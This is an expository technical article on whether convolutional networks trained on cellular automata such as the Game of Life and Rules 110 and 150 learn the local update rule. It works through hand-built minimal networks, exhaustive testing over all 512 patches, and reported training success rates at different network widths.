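# Do convolutional networks trained on cellular automata learn the local update rule?

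## Cellular automata, convolutional networks and what it means to learn the rule

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes in discrete steps. Each cell holds one of a few states, in the simplest case 0 or 1. At every step all the cells update at once, and one fixed rule determines each cell's new state from its current state and those of nearby cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* (2012) describes this locality as the absence of any "actions at a distance". John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam developed the idea in the 1940s, and Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network*, list later uses in biology, chemistry and physics. The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970.

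A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small calculation at every position of a grid. Engineers mostly use these networks on images, where nobody can write down the function the network should compute. For a cellular automaton, that function is known and every case can be listed, so a researcher can train a network on examples of the automaton's behaviour and compare what it learned with the complete rule. Springer and Kenyon (2020) did this in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life* and found that the smallest networks able to compute the Game of Life rarely learned it, although they compute it perfectly when their weights are set by hand.

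### The rule as a table

The neighbourhood of a cell is the set of cells that decide its next state, the cell itself included. In the simplest automata the cells stand in a row, and the neighbourhood consists of a cell and the cells to its left and right. Three cells with two states each can form 2³ = 8 patterns, so the rule is a table with eight entries, one next state for each pattern. Each entry can be 0 or 1, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Stephen Wolfram analysed these automata in *Statistical mechanics of cellular automata* (1983) and called them elementary. The rules carry numbers from 0 to 255, which come from reading the eight next states as a binary number, a scheme that Wolfram, in *More Cellular Automata*, sets out for the whole family. This is the table for Rule 110:

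| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 01101110, is the decimal number 110 written in binary. In the row 0 1 1 1 0, the rule changes the middle cell to 0 because its neighbourhood is 111. The cell to its left has the neighbourhood 011 and stays at 1.

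In the Game of Life, the cells lie on a square grid, and the neighbourhood is the 3×3 patch around a cell. Each cell is either dead (state 0) or alive (state 1), so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patches. The rule table has one entry for each patch, which makes 2⁵¹² possible tables. Conway's table has a very short description. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise stays dead.

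In a patch whose rows, from top to bottom, are 1 0 0, 0 1 1 and 0 0 1, the centre cell is alive. It has three live neighbours, at the top left, right and bottom right, so it survives. If the top-right cell were alive too, the centre would have four live neighbours and die. If the centre were dead with the original three neighbours alive, it would come alive.

The positions of those three neighbours made no difference, because the next state depends only on the cell's own state and its number of live neighbours, from 0 to 8. That gives 2 × 9 = 18 cases, here called situations. The 512 entries of the table fall into them as follows.

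| Live neighbours | Ways to arrange them | Next state of a dead cell | Next state of a live cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | dead | dead |
| 1 | 8 | dead | dead |
| 2 | 28 | dead | alive |
| 3 | 56 | alive | alive |
| 4 | 70 | dead | dead |
| 5 | 56 | dead | dead |
| 6 | 28 | dead | dead |
| 7 | 8 | dead | dead |
| 8 | 1 | dead | dead |

A cell will be live at the next step in only three situations: it is currently dead with three live neighbours (56 patches), live with three (56) or live with two (28). These make up 140 of the 512 patches, and the other 372 give a dead cell.

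In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) put the same rule into a form that suits a network better. A cell is alive at the next step if its 3×3 patch, including the centre, has at least three live cells and the cell has at most three live neighbours. Both conditions compare a count with a threshold, which a single unit of a neural network can do.

### The parts of a convolutional network

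A unit in a 3×3 convolution has nine weights, one for each position in the patch, and one further number, the bias. At each cell of the board it multiplies the nine states around that cell by the nine weights, adds the products and adds the bias:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉.

It does this at every cell with the same ten numbers, so its output is a new grid the same size as the board. A unit with a weight of 0 at the centre, weights of 1 everywhere else and a bias of 0 would output each cell's number of live neighbours. At the edge of the board, part of the window falls outside, so researchers have to choose how to treat the cells there. Springer and Kenyon count all cells beyond the edge as dead. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, join opposite edges, so the board wraps round.

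A weighted sum cannot express the Game of Life by itself. A dead cell comes alive only when exactly three of its neighbours are alive, so the sum would have to be below a threshold at two live neighbours, above it at three and below it again at four. This is impossible because the sum, averaged over all arrangements of the neighbours, changes linearly with the number of live neighbours. Stacking several weighted sums does not help, since the result is still a weighted sum. Networks therefore pass each sum through an activation function, usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network often ends with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers can read a value above 0.5 as "alive".

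The remaining part is the 1×1 convolution, which forms a weighted sum of several units' outputs at one position and uses nothing from other positions. The network in Springer and Kenyon's experiments has a layer of 3×3 units with ReLU, then a layer of 1×1 units with ReLU, then a final 1×1 unit with a sigmoid. Its smallest version for one step of the Game of Life has two 3×3 units and one 1×1 unit before the final unit, which makes 20 + 3 + 2 = 25 adjustable numbers, including biases. This is a minimal network, meaning the smallest of its architecture that can compute the rule exactly.

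Training starts from random weights, which Springer and Kenyon draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weights are random because two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights would receive identical corrections and remain copies of each other. The network then predicts the next state of a few boards (eight at a time in this case), and a loss function measures how far its predictions are from the actual next states. The training program computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The loss usually settles after many thousands of these steps.

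The program makes only small local improvements to the weights, so their final values depend on their starting values, and the same network can succeed from one random start and fail from another. Studies therefore report a success rate over many runs. With ReLU, a unit whose sum is negative outputs 0, and the output stays at 0 under any tiny change of the weights, so the gradient is also zero. Training therefore doesn't correct the weights of a unit whose sum is negative on every patch.

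### Why the network's structure suits the automaton

A cellular automaton applies one function of a small neighbourhood at every cell, and so does a convolutional layer. In Spitznagel and Keuper's description, a convolution collects information from the neighbourhood, and 1×1 convolutions then compute the update from it. A one-step network with a single 3×3 layer cannot make a cell's next state depend on anything two cells away, and it cannot use different rules in different parts of the board. The architecture therefore guarantees both properties of the automaton, and the network can run unchanged on a board of any size.

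This greatly reduces the number of weights. A layer that connected every cell of a 32×32 board to every cell of the next one would need more than a million, while a 3×3 unit needs ten. It also provides more training examples per board. Lucas, Dockhorn and colleagues (2019), in *A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning*, compared learning a map from whole boards to whole boards with learning a map from 3×3 patches to single cells. One step of a 30×30 board gives a whole-board learner one example and a local learner 900. On such boards, a table that recorded each patch and its outcome was complete after 20 steps of the game. An auto-encoder, a network that compresses the whole board into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the next board from it, reached only low accuracy after 100,000 steps. That network also contained convolutional layers, but compressing the whole board discarded the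 locality. Lucas and colleagues call the auto-encoder runs preliminary, and a better-tuned network might have done more with the data, but the gap is wide enough to show that locality makes the problem much easier.

Even with a 3×3 window, a network would still have to learn from examples that the next state depends only on the cell's own state and the number of live neighbours. The nine weights of a unit are independent, and nothing in the architecture makes the eight neighbours interchangeable. With enough units, such a network can represent any of the 2⁵¹² rule tables, but only 2¹⁸ (262,144) of them depend solely on the 18 combinations of cell state and live-neighbour count.

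### What "learning the rule" can mean

Studies in this field have used the phrase "learned the Game of Life" to make claims about a network's outputs, its inner workings or its behavior on cases absent from its training data. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

Judged by its outputs, a network has learned the rule if it gives the right next state for all 512 entries of the table. Springer and Kenyon use a similar definition, counting a run as successful only if the trained network predicts every possible board perfectly.

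A claim about inner workings is that the network's units compute the quantities people use to state the rule, above all the number of live neighbours. Perfect outputs do not establish this, because a network can also produce them from a stored list of answers. One such network has a 3×3 unit for each of the 140 patches that produce a live cell. Each unit has a weight of +1 wherever its patch has a live cell, a weight of −1 wherever its patch has a dead cell, and a bias of 1 − k, where k is the number of live cells in the patch. The unit's sum on its own patch is k + (1 − k) = 1. Every cell that differs lowers the sum by 1, so the sum on all other patches is 0 or less, and ReLU makes it 0. A 1×1 convolution that adds up the 140 outputs then gives 1 for exactly the right patches and 0 for the rest. The network is right on the whole table, although none of its units counts neighbours.

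Training can also produce exact solutions whose inner workings are far from obvious. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) trained a circuit of logic gates (AND, OR, XOR and so on) in place of weighted sums. Their training grid contained all 512 patches, and the finished circuit got every one right. It used 336 active gates, although the rule can be written in two sentences. The perfect score doesn't show whether any group of those gates counts neighbours, and finding out would require examining the circuit itself.

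A network could also compute the rule's quantities internally and still produce wrong outputs. For example, one unit might count live neighbours correctly while a later layer sets a threshold slightly too high, so that dead cells with four live neighbours come alive.

The claim about absent cases is that the network gives the right answer for neighbourhoods that never occurred in its training data. If 32 of the 512 patches are missing, then 2³² different rule tables, more than four billion, agree with the training data. Which of them the network computes depends on its architecture and how it is trained. A network biased towards counting neighbours would fill the gaps correctly, because the missing patches share their situations with patches that did occur (unless an entire situation is missing). The network with 140 separate units would do badly, because it would have no unit for a missing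 patch and would output 0 even when the correct answer is 1.

Lucas and colleagues tested learners of both sorts. Their "exact learner" stores the patches it has observed and answers "dead" for all others. Their other main learner was a decision tree, which sorts patches by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about single cells. As the tree observed more of the game, the number of patches it predicted correctly grew much faster than the number it had observed, so it was getting unfamiliar patches right. Such scores can mislead, because 372 of the 512 entries are "dead", and a learner that has observed nothing and always answers "dead" is right on 73 percent of the table. Unobserved patches whose correct outcome is a live cell are a much better test.

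A model can fit its training examples of even a very short rule and still fail on new ones. Under Rule 150, an elementary cellular automaton, a cell's next state is 1 if an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are 1. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) reports models that fitted a fairly small training set for this rule but rarely got new examples right within the training budget. The architecture also matters, because a one-step network that sees only the three-cell neighbourhood and is right on all eight possible inputs will be right on every new example.

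Many experiments on the Game of Life do not test how a network handles patches missing from its training data. Springer and Kenyon give each training board a random density between 0 and 1, which is the probability that each cell is alive. A particular nine-cell patch with k live cells then appears at a given position with probability 1/(10 × C(9,k)), where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k cells out of nine. For the rarest patches, those with four or five live cells, the probability is 1 in 1,260. In a million boards of 32×32 cells, even these patches each appear more than 700,000 times on average. Gaps in the data therefore do not explain their networks' failures, and their networks' successes are not evidence about patches missing from training.

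### The exhaustive test

Checking a one-step network against the whole rule table takes very little work. Its output at a cell depends only on the nine states in the window, and it applies the same function at every cell. We can therefore feed it each of the 512 possible patches and compare its output at the centre with the rule. If all 512 outputs are right, this proves that the network is right on every board of every size. The proof also covers the edges if cells beyond the edge count as dead, because a window that hangs over the edge is then one of the 512 patches. Lucas and colleagues use the same fact to turn any local learner, such as a decision tree or a neural network, into a table of 512 entries that behaves identically and runs faster.

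For some networks, it is enough to test one patch for each of the 18 situations. Bibin and Dereventsov list 18 output values for a network whose weights they set by hand, and the list is complete because all eight neighbours have the same weight. Training does not guarantee equal weights, so a trained network may handle three live neighbours in a row correctly and three scattered ones wrongly. Only a test of all 512 patches would expose the difference.

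Predictions further ahead are harder to check. The state of a cell two steps from now depends on its neighbours' next states, and these depend on their neighbours in turn, so the window grows to 5×5. That makes 2²⁵ patches, about 34 million. For three steps the window is 7×7, and there are 2⁴⁹ patches, about 563 trillion. A program that checks a million patches per second would finish the two-step test in 34 seconds and would need almost 18 years for the three-step test. (Cells near the edge need an extra check in both cases, since the cells outside stay dead at the intermediate steps as well.)

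When a network predicts more than one step, perfect outputs are also weaker evidence of how it computed them. Springer and Kenyon argue that their networks must learn the underlying rule to solve the task, because each stage can only use a 3×3 window. For one step this is true by definition, as long as "the rule" means the table. But a two-step network might produce the right final board without computing the board in between. The wider versions pass several numbers per cell from the first stage to the second, and none of these has to be the cell's state after one step.

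Most studies measure accuracy on random boards, but how well this tests a network depends on the density of live cells. Suppose a network is right on every patch except the one in which all nine cells are alive. At a density of 0.38, which several of these studies use, that patch appears with probability 0.38⁹, or about 1 in 6,000. The network would get 99.98 percent of cells right, and at most about one 32×32 board in six would contain an error. At a density of 0.1, the probability is one in a billion, and a tester would need about a million boards to see the mistake once. Boards with densities spread evenly between 0 and 1 are much more likely to reveal it, because the all-live patch then makes up a tenth of all windows.

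Ahmed and Davis judge success on 304 boards of 32×32 cells. These include states that evolved from random starts and hand-picked patterns such as gliders, small shapes that travel across the board. Training stops once a network is perfect on all the boards for two updates in a row. A network that meets this standard is very probably exact, since it must get about 311,000 cells right each time. But this isn't guaranteed, because the selection of boards doesn't ensure that every possible patch occurs. A lone glider has five live cells, for example, so its board has no patch with more than five. Testing the network on all 512 possible patches would take about one six-hundredth as many predictions and would establish with certainty whether it is exact.

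## Networks built by hand that compute the rule exactly

Anyone who knows an automaton's rule can work out a network's weights on paper and set them without training. If the network's outputs are right for every entry of the rule table, the architecture can represent the rule, so a failed training run on it must have some other cause. Springer and Kenyon used such a network as the reference point for their training experiments, and its weights are simple enough to check by hand.

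### The Game of Life with two ReLU units

Let n be the number of live neighbours and c the cell's own state, 0 or 1. The first layer has two 3×3 units:

h₁ = ReLU(n + 0.1c − 3)

h₂ = ReLU(n + c − 2)

Both units have a weight of 1 on each of the eight neighbours. The centre weight is 0.1 in h₁ and 1 in h₂, and the biases are −3 and −2. A 1×1 unit combines the two outputs into

y = ReLU(h₂ − 10h₁),

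and the final unit outputs sigmoid(40y − 20).

The unit h₂ is positive as soon as the 3×3 patch contains three live cells. The unit h₁ stays at or near 0 up to three live neighbours and reaches at least 1 at four. Because its output counts ten times in the next layer, it then cancels h₂ completely. These are the cases that decide whether the network is right:

| n | c | h₁ | h₂ | h₂ − 10h₁ | y | Next state |
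|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | alive |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | alive |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | alive |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −8 | 0 | dead |
| 4 | 1 | 1.1 | 3 | −8 | 0 | dead |

With no live neighbours, both units output 0. With three or more, h₂ − 10h₁ equals (n + c − 2) − (10n + c − 30) = 28 − 9n, which is 1 at three neighbours and −8 or lower at four or more. The cell's own state, c, cancels because its weight in h₁ is 0.1, which becomes 1 when multiplied by 10. The network is therefore right in all 18 situations, and because the eight neighbours have equal weights, it is right on all 512 patches.

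Of the network's 25 adjustable numbers, 23 belong to the first two layers (including a bias of 0 in the 1×1 unit) and two to the final unit. Springer and Kenyon describe the final unit as a convenience. It turns y = 1 into a number about two billionths below 1, and y = 0 into a number just as far above 0. Since y is exactly 0 or 1, the grid of y values is a board, and a second copy of the first two layers can compute the next step from it. Each copy has 23 adjustable numbers, so a network for k steps has 23k + 2, or 117 for five steps.

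### Why one ReLU unit is too few and one squared unit is enough

For a dead cell with two, three and four live neighbours, the correct outputs are 0, 1 and 0. A single ReLU unit followed by a single sigmoid unit cannot produce this rise and fall. Neither function decreases as its input grows, so the network amounts to comparing one weighted sum with a threshold, and the averaging argument against weighted sums applies to it unchanged. In Springer and Kenyon's network, h₂ produces the rise and h₁ produces the fall.

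An activation function that falls and rises by itself removes the need for a second unit. Let

x = 2n + c.

This gives each of the 18 situations its own number from 0 to 17, with dead cells on the even numbers and live cells on the odd ones. The situations that lead to a live cell turn out to be neighbours on this scale:

| x | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell now | live | dead | live | dead | live | dead | live |
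| Live neighbours | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| (x − 6)² | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Next state | dead | dead | alive | alive | alive | dead | dead |

A cell is alive at the next step exactly when x, twice its number of live neighbours plus its own state (0 or 1), is 5, 6 or 7. The square (x − 6)² is then at most 1, and otherwise at least 4, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the two cases. The network needs one 3×3 unit with a weight of 2 on each neighbour, a weight of 1 at the centre and a bias of −6. It squares that unit's sum and passes the result to a final sigmoid unit, for a total of 12 parameters. Training could produce this square in an activation function that is a polynomial with adjustable coefficients.

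### What "minimal" depends on

A network with only one 3×3 unit can compute one step of the Game of Life. A reviewer of Springer and Kenyon's paper found it as a counterexample to their claim that an architecture with fewer layers or filters than theirs could not do this, and they describe it in a footnote. The unit counts the live neighbours, and a special activation function turns the count into 0 for two neighbours, 1 for three and −1 for any other number. The network then adds the cell's own state. The total is 1 or 2 if the cell should be alive in the next step and 0 or −1 if it should be dead, and a step function converts the total into the next state.

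This design needs two activation functions that ordinary networks do not use and a connection that carries the input past the first layer. The step function is also flat on both sides of its jump, so its gradient there is zero and cannot guide training. Springer and Kenyon therefore limit their claim to conventional feedforward networks with ReLU. Bibin and Dereventsov likewise exclude residual connections (links that skip a layer) and unusual layers or activations.

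Even with that limit, a network can compute the rule with 17 weights, including biases, rather than 25. Its first layer has a single 3×3 unit that computes x = 2n + c, which ReLU leaves unchanged because x is never negative. Two 1×1 units then compute a = ReLU(x − 4) and b = ReLU(x − 7), and the final unit outputs sigmoid(40(a − 10b) − 20). Since a − 10b is 1, 2 or 3 when x is 5, 6 or 7, 0 when x is smaller, and −6 or less when x is larger, the network is right in every situation. It has three layers and four units, like Springer and Kenyon's network, but needs only 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 weights because just one of its units has a 3×3 window. Their 25 is the minimum for a family of networks in which the first layer has twice as many units as the second.

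The count also changes with what the last layer has to deliver. Bibin and Dereventsov leave out the sigmoid unit and arrive at 23 numbers. In one of their versions the two 3×3 units use tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and the output is

ReLU(2·tanh(n + 0.6c − 2.4) − 2·tanh(n + 0.4c − 3.6) − 1).

The difference between two S-curves is a bump. For a dead cell, one curve crosses zero at n = 2.4 and the other at 3.6, so the bump is centred on three live neighbours. For a live cell, the crossings move to 1.8 and 3.2, which moves the centre to 2.5, halfway between the two counts that let the cell survive. The output is 1.15 for a birth and 1.06 for either kind of survival. A dead cell with two or four live neighbours gets 0.08, and all other cases give 0. Rounding makes every prediction correct, although the loss never reaches zero. The ReLU network of Springer and Kenyon outputs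 exact values of y, which matters when the output becomes the input to another step.

A third set of weights, from the blog post *Neural networks vs Conway's Game of Life* (2020), follows the wording of the rule most closely. One sigmoid unit computes f = sigmoid(40 − 10n), which is near 1 when there are at most three live neighbours. Another computes g = sigmoid(10(n + c) − 20), which is near 1 when the patch has at least three live cells. The output unit, sigmoid(50f + 50g − 80), exceeds one half only if both f and g are close to 1. When n = 4 or n + c = 2, one of them is exactly 0.5 and the output is about sigmoid(−5), or 0.007. The network gets all 512 patches right when the post's code runs it.

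### Two elementary rules

The same methods work in one dimension, where the whole rule table fits in a few lines. Let L, C and R be the states of the left, middle and right cells, and let s = L + C + R. Under Rule 150 the next state is 1 if s is odd, so the outputs for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3 have to be 0, 1, 0 and 1. Three ReLU units achieve this:

ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2).

The coefficients follow from the slopes of the zigzag. ReLU(s) rises by 1 per step. The output must fall by 1 per step after s = 1, so the slope changes by −2 there, and it changes by +2 at s = 2, where the output starts to rise again. For s = 0 to 3, the outputs are 0, 1, 2 − 2 = 0 and 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Each unit adds one bend, so a rule that alternates more often needs more units. The odd-or-even rule on a nine-cell patch needs nine units with this method.

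Rule 110 does not depend on s alone, since 010 leads to 1 and 100 leads to 0. It does have a short description: the next state is 1 if C or R is 1, except when all three cells are 1. In ReLU units this becomes

ReLU(C + R) − ReLU(C + R − 1) − ReLU(s − 2).

The first two terms together give 1 whenever at least one of C and R is 1. The last term removes that 1 for the neighbourhood 111 and is 0 otherwise.

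| Neighbourhood | ReLU(C + R) | ReLU(C + R − 1) | ReLU(s − 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column agrees with the rule table in all eight cases.

A single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can compute 104 of the 256 elementary rules without a hidden layer, according to Wolfram in *Neural network models*, a note to his book *A New Kind of Science*. One example he gives is Rule 178, in which the next state is 1 exactly when L − C + R is at least 1. Rule 110 is not among the 104. Changing R from 0 to 1 switches its output on when the other two cells are 0 and off when they are both 1, and a single fixed weight on R cannot do both. Threshold rules become very rare as the neighbourhood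 grows. *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ of them for nine cells, for which there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ possible rule tables.

### Constructions that work for any rule

All the networks described so far rely on a short description of the rule, but most rule tables have no such description. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (Gilpin, 2020) gives two constructions that need only the table.

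One construction is template matching, which stores any rule table as a list of patches, as the network of 140 units does for the Game of Life. Each table entry gets its own 3×3 unit, which outputs 1 on that entry's patch and 0 on every other patch. Gilpin uses a large negative weight at the positions of dead cells, though −1 would also work.

Entries whose next state is 0 need no unit, as Gilpin points out, so the size of the network depends on how many entries produce a 1. Rule 110 takes five units. The Game of Life takes 140, which with the output layer gives 1,541 parameters, about sixty times as many as in Springer and Kenyon's network. The method needs much larger networks when cells have more states, because the table for three states and nine cells already has 3⁹ = 19,683 entries.

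Gilpin's other construction spreads the computation over many layers, which gradually merge entries that have the same next state. The network first has to give each patch its own code. Gilpin divides the nine cells, read row by row, into a group of five and a group of four. The groups can form 2⁵ = 32 and 2⁴ = 16 patterns, and each pattern has its own template unit, for a total of 48. Every patch activates exactly two units, one from each group. For example, the patch 101000111 activates the units for 10100 and 0111.

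The following layers are 1×1 convolutions, and each of their units responds to several codes. In Gilpin's example, a layer has five units and exactly two are active at a time, so there are ten possible codes. A unit in the next layer with weights −1, −2, −1, 0 and −2 and a bias of 2 outputs 1 for the codes 10010 and 00110 and 0 for the other eight. If these two codes stand for patches with the same next state, later layers don't have to distinguish them. Merging codes in pairs reduces 512 codes to 256, then to 128, and after eight layers to two, one for each next state. Gilpin suggests that this search may be preferable to template matching when a rule has many states or a large neighbourhood.

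For the Game of Life, Gilpin uses neither method in pure form. One 3×3 unit copies the cell's state, and four others count its live neighbours with biases of −1, −2, −3 and −4. Two 1×1 units then combine these five outputs:

ReLU(4/3·ReLU(n − 2) − 8/3·ReLU(n − 3) − 1/3·ReLU(n − 4) − 1/3)

ReLU(3/2·c + 5/4·ReLU(n − 1) − 5·ReLU(n − 2) − 1/4·ReLU(n − 3) − 1/4·ReLU(n − 4) − 7/4)

The upper expression is 1 for exactly three live neighbours and 0 otherwise, whatever the state of the cell. The lower one is 1 only for a live cell with exactly two live neighbours. Their sum is the next state. With 64 numbers, this network is larger than it has to be. It also works differently from the two-unit networks, detecting each situation that leads to a live cell separately, while Springer and Kenyon's network sets a lower and an upper limit.

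Template matching proves that a wide enough convolutional network can represent any of the 2⁵¹² rule tables, but not that gradient descent will reach the necessary weights from a random start. Gilpin also expects training to produce many other representations, so only measurement can show whether a trained network's units resemble templates, a search or neighbour counts.

### Many weight settings for one function

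Even within one architecture, many sets of weights are correct. ReLU(αz) equals α·ReLU(z) for every positive α, so we can multiply all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias by α and divide its outgoing weights by α without changing the network's output. In Springer and Kenyon's network, h₁ could have neighbour weights of 10, a centre weight of 1 and a bias of −30. Its weight in the next layer would then be −1 instead of −10. We can also reorder the units in a layer, as long as their outgoing weights move with them. The 140 template units for the Game of Life have more than 10²⁴¹ possible orders.

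*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys parameter changes that leave a network's outputs the same, for many types of layer. Reordering units works with any activation function that treats all units alike. Rescaling requires a function like ReLU, and reversing signs works with tanh because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). In Bibin and Dereventsov's network, reversing every sign in the second unit and changing its outgoing weight from −2 to 2 leaves all outputs unchanged.

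A sigmoid unit allows a similar reversal if the next bias changes too. The blog post on the Game of Life gives an example from a trained version of its network, in which the units respond to the opposite conditions from the hand-set ones. One trained unit responds to four or more live neighbours, and the other to at most two live cells in the patch. Their outgoing weights are negative, so the network outputs a live cell only when both units are close to 0.

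For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that arbitrarily close to any weight setting there is one for which rescaling and reordering are the only changes that preserve the function. Other settings allow more. Apart from some immediate cases, the additional freedom comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. We can use it to turn round the last unit in the formula for Rule 150, which gives

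3ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(2 − s) − 4.

The new formula also gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, although its weights can't be obtained by rescaling or reordering the old ones. The two formulas would differ for negative s, which never occurs in the automaton.

Ramakrishnan's theorem is about networks that agree on all real-valued inputs. A network for the Game of Life only has to be right on 512 patches of zeros and ones, and only after rounding, so many more weight settings work. With the other weights of Springer and Kenyon's network fixed, the centre weight of h₁ can take any value between −0.75 and 0.15 without changing any rounded prediction. All 25 parameters can also change slightly at the same time without affecting the predictions. The correct settings therefore fill regions of the space of possible weights, but only about 4.7 percent of Springer and Kenyon's training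 runs with the minimal one-step network ended in such a region.

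## Training networks of minimal width on the Game of Life

A network with 25 weights can compute one step of the Game of Life without error. Springer and Kenyon studied how often training finds such weights from a random start, and how much wider a network must be for training to usually succeed. They presented their results at a neural network conference in 2021. Most later work on the question is an attempt to explain or overturn those results.

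### The experiment

All the networks in the study belong to one family, L(n,m), where n is the number of steps ahead the network has to predict and m is its width relative to the minimal network. Each network consists of n stages and a final sigmoid unit. Each stage has 2m units with a 3×3 window, followed by m units with a 1×1 window, all with ReLU. L(1,1) is the network with 25 weights. L(2,4) predicts two steps ahead and has eight 3×3 units and four 1×1 units in each stage.

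Springer and Kenyon used the same distribution of initial weights, with a standard deviation of 1, for networks of every size. They trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts each weight's step size based on its recent gradients. At their learning rate of 0.001, a weight typically moves by no more than about 0.001 per update. The loss was binary cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to a cell's correct next state, averaged over all cells.

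Each network trained on a million random 32×32 boards, eight per update, for a total of 125,000 updates. Springer and Kenyon tested one to five steps of the Game of Life and widths up to 24 times the minimum, skipping some combinations to save computing time. For each combination they tested, they trained 64 networks in parallel on the same boards, so the networks differed only in their initial weights.

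A network had to be perfect to count as a success. In TechTalks' *Why neural networks struggle with the Game of Life* (2020), Springer said that a network that "fails even once" has not learned the rules. The paper does not describe how Springer and Kenyon checked this. They treated a network as having learned the task in the first epoch, or block of 10,000 boards, in which its loss fell below 0.01, but a network below this threshold could still make errors. A wrong prediction adds at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to a cell's loss, so up to 1.4 percent of cells could be wrong. A one-step network that failed on only one patch with four live cells could have a loss of 0.0006. If Springer and Kenyon used the same threshold to decide which runs succeeded, they may have counted a few nearly perfect networks as successes.

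### Counting the weights

The width m is not the factor by which the number of weights grows. For one step, the layers of L(1,m) contain the following numbers of weights, including biases:

- 2m units with a 3×3 window have 9 + 1 weights each, or 20m in total.
- m units with a 1×1 window each take input from all 2m units before them, which makes m(2m + 1) = 2m² + m.
- The final unit has m + 1.

A network m times as wide as the minimal one has 2m² + 22m + 1 weights, which is 25 for the minimal network, 53 for double width and 85 for triple width. Ahmed and Davis give 69 for triple width, which is three times 23, the number of weights in the minimal network without its final unit. But tripling the width also triples the number of inputs to each 1×1 unit, so that layer grows from 3 weights to 21.

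For longer predictions the difference is much larger. From the second stage on, each 3×3 unit takes nine inputs from each of the m units before it, so every additional stage has 2m(9m + 1) + 2m² + m = 20m² + 3m weights. That is 23 weights at m = 1, as in the hand-built network, and 11,592 at m = 24.

### Success rates

Three of the 64 minimal one-step networks (4.7 percent) learned the rule. None of the minimal networks for two or more steps did. The table shows how wide the networks had to be for more than half of the runs to succeed.

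| Steps ahead | Successful minimal networks | Weights at minimal width | Width at which over half succeeded | Weights at that width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 64 | 25 | 3 times | 85 |
| 2 | none | 48 | 4 times | 453 |
| 3 | none | 71 | more than 24 times | more than 24,865 |
| 4 | none | 94 | more than 24 times | more than 36,457 |
| 5 | none | 117 | more than 24 times | more than 48,049 |

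Three successes in 64 networks are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1 to 13 percent. The interval reflects only variation in the initial weights, because all 64 networks trained on the same boards. Ahmed and Davis later trained 16 minimal ReLU networks with the same optimiser settings but different boards, and none succeeded. If the true rate were 4.7 percent, as measured, this would happen almost half the time, so the two results are consistent.

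The evidence for a difference between one step and two is also weak. If minimal networks for one and two steps were equally likely to succeed, all three successes among the 128 runs would be one-step networks about one time in eight. Minimal two-step networks can learn the task. Bibin and Dereventsov, who trained theirs differently, succeeded in 2 of 100 runs with ReLU and Adam, but they also had no success with three or more steps.

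The effect of width on one-step prediction is far too large to be chance. The summary *Life Is Easier for Big Networks* reports a 60 percent success rate at triple width. With 64 runs, the 95 percent interval is about 47 to 71 percent, which does not overlap with the interval for the minimal network. But it includes values below 50 percent, so a network may need slightly more than triple width to succeed more often than it fails. Springer and Kenyon connect the benefit of width with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a wider network is more likely to contain a small part with lucky initial weights.

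"More than 24 times" means that most networks failed at every width Springer and Kenyon tried, though some succeeded. At eight times the minimal width, some networks learned to predict three or four steps ahead, but none learned to predict five. Among the widest networks, those for four steps succeeded more often than those for three, and those for five did about as well as those for three. Springer and Kenyon had expected each additional step to make the task harder. They suggest that the results for the widest networks might be due to noise or peculiarities of the training boards, or that three, four and five steps might be about equally difficult for this kind of network.

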